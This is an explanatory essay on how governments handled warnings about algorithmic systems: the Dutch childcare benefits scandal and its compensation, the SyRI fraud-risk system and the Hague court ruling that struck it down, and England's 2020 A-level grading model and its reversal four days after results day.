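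The highest court for the Dutch parents' appeals long supported the strict rule, so a legal adviser who objected before March 2017 would have had its case law against her. The head of the data protection authority called the court's rulings "of an unprecedented seriousness", according to DutchNews.nl (2021). In Australia, by contrast, tribunal members had cancelled debts calculated by averaging income, but officials kept the scheme going.

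Few officials faced personal consequences in public. The head of the tax authority promised three senior employees immunity from discipline if they cooperated with an internal inquiry, according to DutchNews.nl's *Civil servants ‘promised immunity from disciplinary action’ over childcare scandal* (2020). The ministry gave PwC's witnesses a similar assurance, which excluded intentional wrongdoing and suspected crimes. Promises like these help investigators learn what happened. But PwC also left out officials' names, so Palmen, who had objected, is the only official below ministerial rank named in its report.

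### Compensation in 2026

About 69,000 people applied for compensation, and the state recognised more than 43,000 of them as victims. They received an average of over €40,000 after a full assessment, according to Rijksoverheid's *Kabinet zet in op verder opschalen van aanvullende schaderoutes* (2026). That comes to at least €1.7 billion, excluding the cost of clearing debts, compensating further damage and running the operation. Rijksoverheid's *Alle gedupeerde ouders hebben de integrale beoordeling doorlopen* (2026) reports that every recognised parent gets at least €30,000 and that about 7,400 had objections pending in February.

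About 19,000 parents had claimed for further damage by March, such as the loss of a home or job, and 3,300 of them had received compensation. Most choose a foundation that hears their story first. It handles about 300 cases a month but needs to handle 675 to make everyone an offer by the end of 2027, according to Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in*. At the current rate, this would take until about mid-2029. The state's liability may also grow. On 25 November a court in The Hague held it liable for harm to the children of an affected parent, according to *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*, parliamentary questions by Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026).

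Palmen now runs this operation as state secretary, and it has its own dispute about ignored warnings. In June, NL Times (2026) reported a newspaper's claim that at least 20,000 of the compensated parents were not victims, and that senior officials and politicians had repeatedly ignored officials who said so. The claim rests on unnamed sources. If the officials put their warnings in writing, the ministry could settle part of the dispute by publishing those warnings and any replies.

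### Publishing advice and registering algorithms

After the 2020 inquiry, the cabinet promised to publish the notes that ministers base their decisions on, and in July 2021 ministries began attaching them to bills and letters to parliament. Until then, governments had routinely withheld officials' personal views on policy. The change makes it harder for a minister to hide that officials advised against a decision.

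Publishing notes to ministers would not have brought out Palmen's memorandum, which never went to a minister. It might have revealed that the memorandum existed, because the draft factsheets that officials filed with a note to Snel on 11 June 2019 referred to it. If the ministry had published that note with its attachments, MPs could have found the reference 16 months earlier. There is little evidence yet on whether publication improves the advice or the answers to it. Officials who expect outsiders to read a note may phone instead, or soften the wording as Toeslagen's managers softened Palmen's, and a count of published notes would not show either.

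To cover a warning like hers, an agency would need a rule that applies below ministerial level. The secretary of the management team could register any written legal advice that a practice is unlawful, and the managers could have a month to answer it. If they rejected the advice, it would go to the head of the organisation with their reasons.

Public bodies use the public algorithm register, which opened in December 2022, to describe the purpose, data and human oversight of their systems. A standard entry has no separate field for objections. An entry for Toeslagen's risk model that listed citizenship would have shown the data protection authority that the 2017 denial was false. The register would have helped the Hawaii parents less, because their trouble began with a team of investigators and a suspicion about their childminding agency.

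The register has also had poor coverage. In October 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit counted 433 AI systems in central government and found only about 5 per cent of them registered.

The reforms have not stopped the benefits agency from knowingly breaking the law either. In an internal memo of September 2025, reported by NL Times, the agency said it would not give parents the documents behind their fraud label. It acknowledged in the same memo that the refusal conflicted with its legal duty to provide information and would not survive an appeal.

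## Outside objections to SyRI and to England's 2020 exam grades

Parliament did not see Sandra Palmen's memorandum for three and a half years. When outside bodies objected to SyRI, another Dutch system for finding benefit fraud, the government published their objections and its answers in the official gazettes. It introduced SyRI anyway, and in 2020 a court struck down the rules behind it. That same year England's exams regulator, Ofqual, replaced cancelled exams with grades from a statistical model, despite several warnings. The UK government abandoned those grades four days after pupils received them.

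### How SyRI picked people out

SyRI stands for *Systeem Risico Indicatie*, or risk indication system. The steps below come from The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020):

1. Two or more public bodies, such as a municipality and the tax authority, asked the minister of social affairs to run a project.
2. A foundation that processes data for municipalities merged their files and replaced names, addresses and citizen numbers with codes.
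3. Software awarded points for each risk indicator, with more points for rarer ones, and picked out everyone above a cut-off. One example of an indicator was a bank balance that grew explosively within a year.
4. The foundation restored the names of those people. Analysts at the ministry's inspectorate removed apparent false positives and decided who deserved a "risk report".
5. The public bodies could then investigate. The minister kept each report in a register for two years, and could pass it to the police and prosecutors if they asked.

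No one was required to tell people that SyRI had processed their data or that a report about them existed, though they could ask whether they were in the register.

The technique predated the law, and 22 anti-fraud projects used SyRI or its precursors between 2008 and 2014. In a parliamentary inquiry hearing published by Tweede Kamer (2023), a witness said that officials had spent some years working out how such data sharing could operate and had consulted the data protection authority. The ministry therefore already had a working practice to defend when it asked for formal advice on the rules.

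### The objections and the minister's answers

The data protection authority, then called the Cbp, and the advisory division of the Council of State advised on those rules, but neither could veto a decree. The advisory division is separate from the division that judged the childcare benefit appeals.

The Council of State first commented on the bill in December 2012, and the government replied in March 2013, according to Tweede Kamer's *Advies Raad van State en nader rapport* (2013). The bill would have let agencies link data to combat "other abuses" as well as fraud, but the government deleted those words on the Council's advice. The Council also warned that checking each project did not excuse lawmakers from defining the powers as concretely as possible. Parliament passed the law in October 2013 and left most of the detail to a decree.

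Staatsblad's *Besluit van 1 september 2014 tot wijziging van het Besluit SUWI* (2014) records that the authority objected to the draft decree and advised the government not to submit it in that form. The Council of State also criticised the draft on 15 May 2014, in Staatscourant's *Advies Raad van State inzake het ontwerpbesluit houdende regels voor fraudeaanpak* (2014). The draft listed 17 categories of data, supposedly to limit what SyRI could use. The Council could hardly think of any personal data that fell outside them, and thought the drafters had wanted as much room as possible.

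The minister, Lodewijk Asscher, answered both bodies point by point. These were the main exchanges:

| Objection | Answer | Effect on the decree |
|---|---|---|
| The 17 categories are too broad (Council) | They follow existing benefit laws, and excluding data in advance is undesirable | Still 17 categories, with tighter definitions |
| Show in advance which data will be selected (authority) | Agreed, but the selection differs by project | Each participating body checks what is necessary |
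| Exclude data above a certain age (Council) | Projects sometimes need a person's history | None; the explanatory note asks participants to justify old data |
| Reconsider using administrative fines (Council) | The data are necessary, and a fine is not criminal data | None |
| Keep medical details out of insurance and reintegration data (Council) | Agreed | SyRI may use only whether someone is insured, or has reintegration duties and meets them |
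| Consider telling people about a report after the investigation (Council) | It would take too much effort and reveal methods to cheats | A clause confirming that nobody will tell them |
| Have the data protection officer report on privacy every year (authority) | A description of the officer's existing powers | None |

The advice improved the decree in other ways. Asscher moved the rules on the register into it, and the foundation and the ministry had about a month to destroy any data that had not led to a report.

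Asscher overruled the Council most plainly on fines. The Council argued that a fine is a punishment. It also argued that ministers had assured parliament that the law gave no basis for using sensitive data, which includes criminal data. Asscher gave a legal argument for treating fines differently. He also wrote, after parliament had passed the law, that the assurance was "not entirely correct".

Asscher's answer on proportionality was weaker. The authority wanted a fuller explanation of why this much data processing was justified. The government replied that it had weighed the matter when it made the law, and referred readers to the notes on the bill. But the law had left the list of data to the decree, so nobody could have weighed that list at the time. The Council also asked for an estimate of SyRI's cost to all the bodies involved and of the money it would bring in. Asscher declined without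 giving a reason, though it is hard to judge whether an intrusion is proportionate without knowing what it is likely to achieve.

The answers also came late for anyone who wanted to contest them. The decree appeared on 11 September 2014 and took effect the next day, but the gazette did not print the Council's advice until 22 September. Press reports in early October led MPs to ask what had changed. In Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de minister van Sociale Zaken en Werkgelegenheid* (2014), Asscher defended SyRI as a careful use of data that public bodies already held. He wrote that a risk report had no legal effect because officials had to investigate and establish a breach before imposing a sanction, and people could then object and appeal.

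### The Hague judgment

In March 2018 a coalition of civil rights groups sued the state, and the trade union federation FNV later joined them. Four local authorities had used SyRI by the time of the ruling, according to DutchNews.nl's *Government’s fraud algorithm SyRI breaks human rights, privacy law* (2020).

The court reviewed the rules under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. A state may interfere with private life for a legitimate purpose if the interference is necessary and fairly balanced against that purpose. The judges accepted that combating fraud was a legitimate aim, that the sums involved were large enough to show a pressing need, and that the state did not have to prove beforehand that SyRI would work. But they struck down the rules because the safeguards were inadequate.

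The objectors' main concern about SyRI was secrecy. The state refused to disclose the indicators or the model, arguing that disclosure would lead people to change their behaviour to avoid detection. The claimants called SyRI a dragnet that used self-learning software, while the state called it a simple decision tree. The Hague District Court accepted that the ministry was not then using self-learning software, but found that the rules allowed it and that the judges could not verify how the system worked.

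This secrecy made it hard for the subject of a risk report to rebut it and prevented outsiders from checking for discrimination. The ministry had used SyRI only in so-called problem districts, and the court saw a risk that the software would link fraud to poverty or an immigrant background. The state pointed out that analysts checked the results by hand. The court found this insufficient because how the analysts chose was also secret.

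Asscher had told both advisers that participants would check which data each project needed, but the judges rejected this answer on proportionality. Each body could judge only its own files. If a municipality supplies addresses, the tax authority supplies incomes and a benefits agency supplies employment records, each can reasonably consider its own contribution modest, even though the merged file describes most of a person's life. No independent party reviewed the whole set before a project began. A steering group advised the minister, but its advice wasn't binding and its members came from bodies with an interest in catching fraud. The ministry had carried out one impact assessment for the legislation and none for the five projects that followed.

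The court declared the SyRI provisions non-binding but left the general law on sharing data between agencies in place. It did not order the state to reveal the model, and it did not decide whether a risk report was a solely automated decision under the GDPR. The government did not appeal.

The court relied on the earlier objections only in part, and mostly at second hand. It never cited the data protection authority's advice on SyRI. It quoted a later Council of State opinion on digital government, which repeated the Council's 2014 criticism, and agreed with that opinion that SyRI was in line with self-learning systems. It also wrote that it was hard to imagine personal data that SyRI could not use, almost repeating the Council's own sentence without crediting it at that point. The judges assessed the safeguards for themselves, and the advisers' disagreement with the minister was not itself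 a ground for the ruling. The secrecy of the model mattered more to the judges than it had to the Council in 2014.

### How the exam model set a grade

In March 2020 the education secretary, Gavin Williamson, cancelled that summer's exams because of the pandemic. On 31 March he formally directed Ofqual to make sure, as far as possible, that the distribution of grades "follows a similar profile to that in previous years".

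Ofqual published its method on results day, in an interim report of more than 300 pages. For A-levels, the exams that English pupils take at 18 and that decide university places, it worked like this:

1. Teachers submitted the grade that each pupil would most likely have achieved, and ranked all the pupils taking the subject at their school.
2. Ofqual took the school's grades in that subject from the previous three years.
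3. It adjusted them if this year's pupils had done better or worse in their exams at 16 than earlier pupils had.
4. It handed out the resulting grades in order of the teachers' ranking.
5. It set national grade boundaries so that the totals for the whole country stayed close to earlier years, which could move pupils who were near a boundary.

For each grade, the third step used this formula:

share of the class = *C* + *r* × (*q* − *p*)

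*C* is the share of the school's past pupils who got the grade. *q* is the share of this year's class predicted to get it, based on national data and the class's earlier exam results, and *p* is the same prediction for the past classes. *r* is the share of pupils whose earlier results Ofqual could find.

Suppose a school has 20 chemistry pupils and Ofqual has earlier results for all of them, so *r* is 1. This example omits the last national step.

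| Grade | Past results (*C*) | Predicted for past classes (*p*) | Predicted for this class (*q*) | Model's share | Pupils, by model | Pupils, by teachers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A* | 0% | 4% | 4% | 0% | 0 | 1 |
| A | 10% | 12% | 17% | 15% | 3 | 4 |
| B | 25% | 24% | 29% | 30% | 6 | 7 |
| C | 35% | 30% | 30% | 35% | 7 | 6 |
| D | 20% | 20% | 15% | 15% | 3 | 2 |
| E | 10% | 10% | 5% | 5% | 1 | 0 |

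The teachers expect their best pupil to get an A*, but the model gives her an A because nobody at the school has had an A* in three years. Her own earlier results count only as one twentieth of the prediction for the class. The pupil ranked last gets an E because the prediction for the class includes one. The model lowers nine of the 20 grades, even though it accounts for this class being stronger than earlier ones.

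The pupil would have kept her A* if she had been in a class of four and the school's past classes had been as small. Ofqual used teachers' grades alone for groups of about five or fewer, and a mixture for groups of up to 15, because a handful of past results is a poor guide to the next pupil's grade. This was statistically sound, but it also favoured schools with many small classes, which were more often private.

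People were involved at the beginning of the process. Teachers' grades had no influence in a class of 20, and teachers couldn't change what the model did with their ranking. Ofqual still told the ICO that there was no automated decision-making, because teachers and exam board staff were involved. Under the ICO's 2026 draft guidance, the teachers' role would probably not have counted as human involvement, since they couldn't change the result.

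### The warnings before results day

The first warning came from Ofqual, the exams regulator. Its chair, Roger Taylor, told MPs in September 2020 that Ofqual had advised Williamson to hold exams with social distancing or, failing that, to delay them. Calculated grades were its third choice. Taylor said Williamson then announced them without consulting Ofqual further.

| When (2020) | Who | Warning or request | Response |
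|---|---|---|---|
| April | Royal Statistical Society | Ofqual should take advice from independent statisticians, and the society offered two | Ofqual asked for a confidentiality agreement, which the society refused |
| April and May | People who answered Ofqual's consultation | Past results would hold back pupils at improving schools | Ofqual declined to adjust for trends, because they predicted later results poorly |
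| Early July | Jon Coles, head of a chain of schools and a former senior education official | The model would give many pupils the wrong grade | Ministers kept the model |
| 11 July | The House of Commons Education Committee | Publish the model immediately, and check it for harm to disadvantaged pupils | Ofqual gave an outline on 21 July and the full method on results day |
| 7 August | Huy Duong, a pupil's father with a background in statistics | About 39 per cent of A-level grades would be lower than the teachers' | No change to the model |

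The society said the agreement would have stopped its experts from commenting on the model for five years. Ofqual had a good reason to keep details secret only until results day in August, since schools might otherwise have worked out their pupils' grades early. Ofqual had a technical advisory group, but the society complained that many of the group's members worked, or had worked, for the government or the exam boards.

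Five weeks before results day, the committee's report, *Getting the Grades They've Earned*, also asked how Ofqual would treat schools that lacked three years of results or had small and variable classes. Outside experts could have tested the answers if Ofqual had published the formula then. The schools minister, Nick Gibb, later said that he had met Ofqual after hearing concerns about poorer pupils and had been reassured.

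In its defence, Ofqual argued that teachers' grades were too generous overall, and that some teachers had been more generous than others. It said in July that accepting these grades would have raised A-level results by about 12 percentage points in one year. Ofqual considered this unfair to pupils from other years who competed for the same university places, and to pupils whose teachers had been strict. It also reported that it had checked the model and found no sign that it widened the gaps between social groups.

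The defence works for the national totals but not for the top chemistry pupil. A model can award the right number of A*s across the country and still give many of them to the wrong people. Once Williamson had fixed the totals, any method that met them had to lower many of the teachers' grades. Ofqual could have made the model more accurate, but a critic who thought it wrong to lower so many grades was objecting to the minister's direction.

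### Four days in August

Pupils received their A-level grades on 13 August. The model had lowered 39.1 per cent of the teachers' grades, almost exactly what Duong had predicted, and raised 2.2 per cent. Most of the lowered grades fell by one step, but 3.5 per cent of all grades fell by two or more. The share of A and A* grades rose from the year before by 4.7 percentage points at private schools and by 2 points at comprehensives.

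Only a pupil's school could appeal against her grade. At first the school had to show that someone had used the wrong data or applied the process incorrectly. A week before results day, Ofqual also allowed appeals where a school could show that its past results were a poor guide, for instance because it now had an exceptionally able pupil. The chemistry pupil might have won on that ground, but she needed her school to bring the case and the exam board to decide it before her university gave her place away. Nobody could appeal against her teachers' judgement of her rank.

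Scotland abandoned a similar approach on 11 August. That evening Williamson promised that schools in England could appeal using mock exam results. Ofqual published rules for this on 15 August and withdrew them within hours. On 17 August, Ofqual and Williamson announced that every pupil would get the teacher's grade or the model's, whichever was higher, and that this would also apply to the exams taken at 16. About 38 per cent of A-level grades were then A or A*, compared with about 25 per cent in 2019, so the government had accepted the grade inflation that the model was meant to prevent.

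### Which objections got a reason

Asscher gave signed reasons for overruling most of the objections to SyRI, so a reader can tell who decided, what he accepted and what he refused. He merely noted two others, about the annual privacy report and the estimate of costs and proceeds. His reasons were weak where he relied on participants to keep the data in each project to a minimum. Nobody outside could check whether they did, because the model, the indicators and the data used in each project were secret. Only a lawsuit showed that relying on participants was an inadequate safeguard.

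England's record is more scattered. Ofqual gave a proper reason for not adjusting for improving schools, and outsiders could check it against past results. It also had a reason for delaying publication. But it gave no written reason that settled the most important objection, that the model would treat individual pupils unjustly because of their school's past. Widening the grounds for appeal was at best a partial concession. It is also unclear who should have settled the objection, since Williamson had set the aim and Ofqual had designed the method. After the reversal, the prime minister, Boris Johnson, blamed a "mutant algorithm". Taylor accepted a share of the blame and told MPs that it had been a mistake to believe the public would ever accept such grades. If Williamson had been required to answer Ofqual's advice in writing in March, there would at least be a document explaining why he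 preferred calculated grades to delayed exams.

The written answers do not explain why SyRI lasted more than five years and England's grading system four days. A-level pupils all learned their grades on the same morning and could ask what grades their teachers had given them, while people whom SyRI had flagged might never find out. The Council of State had proposed telling people about their risk reports after an investigation ended, but this was one of the suggestions Asscher rejected.
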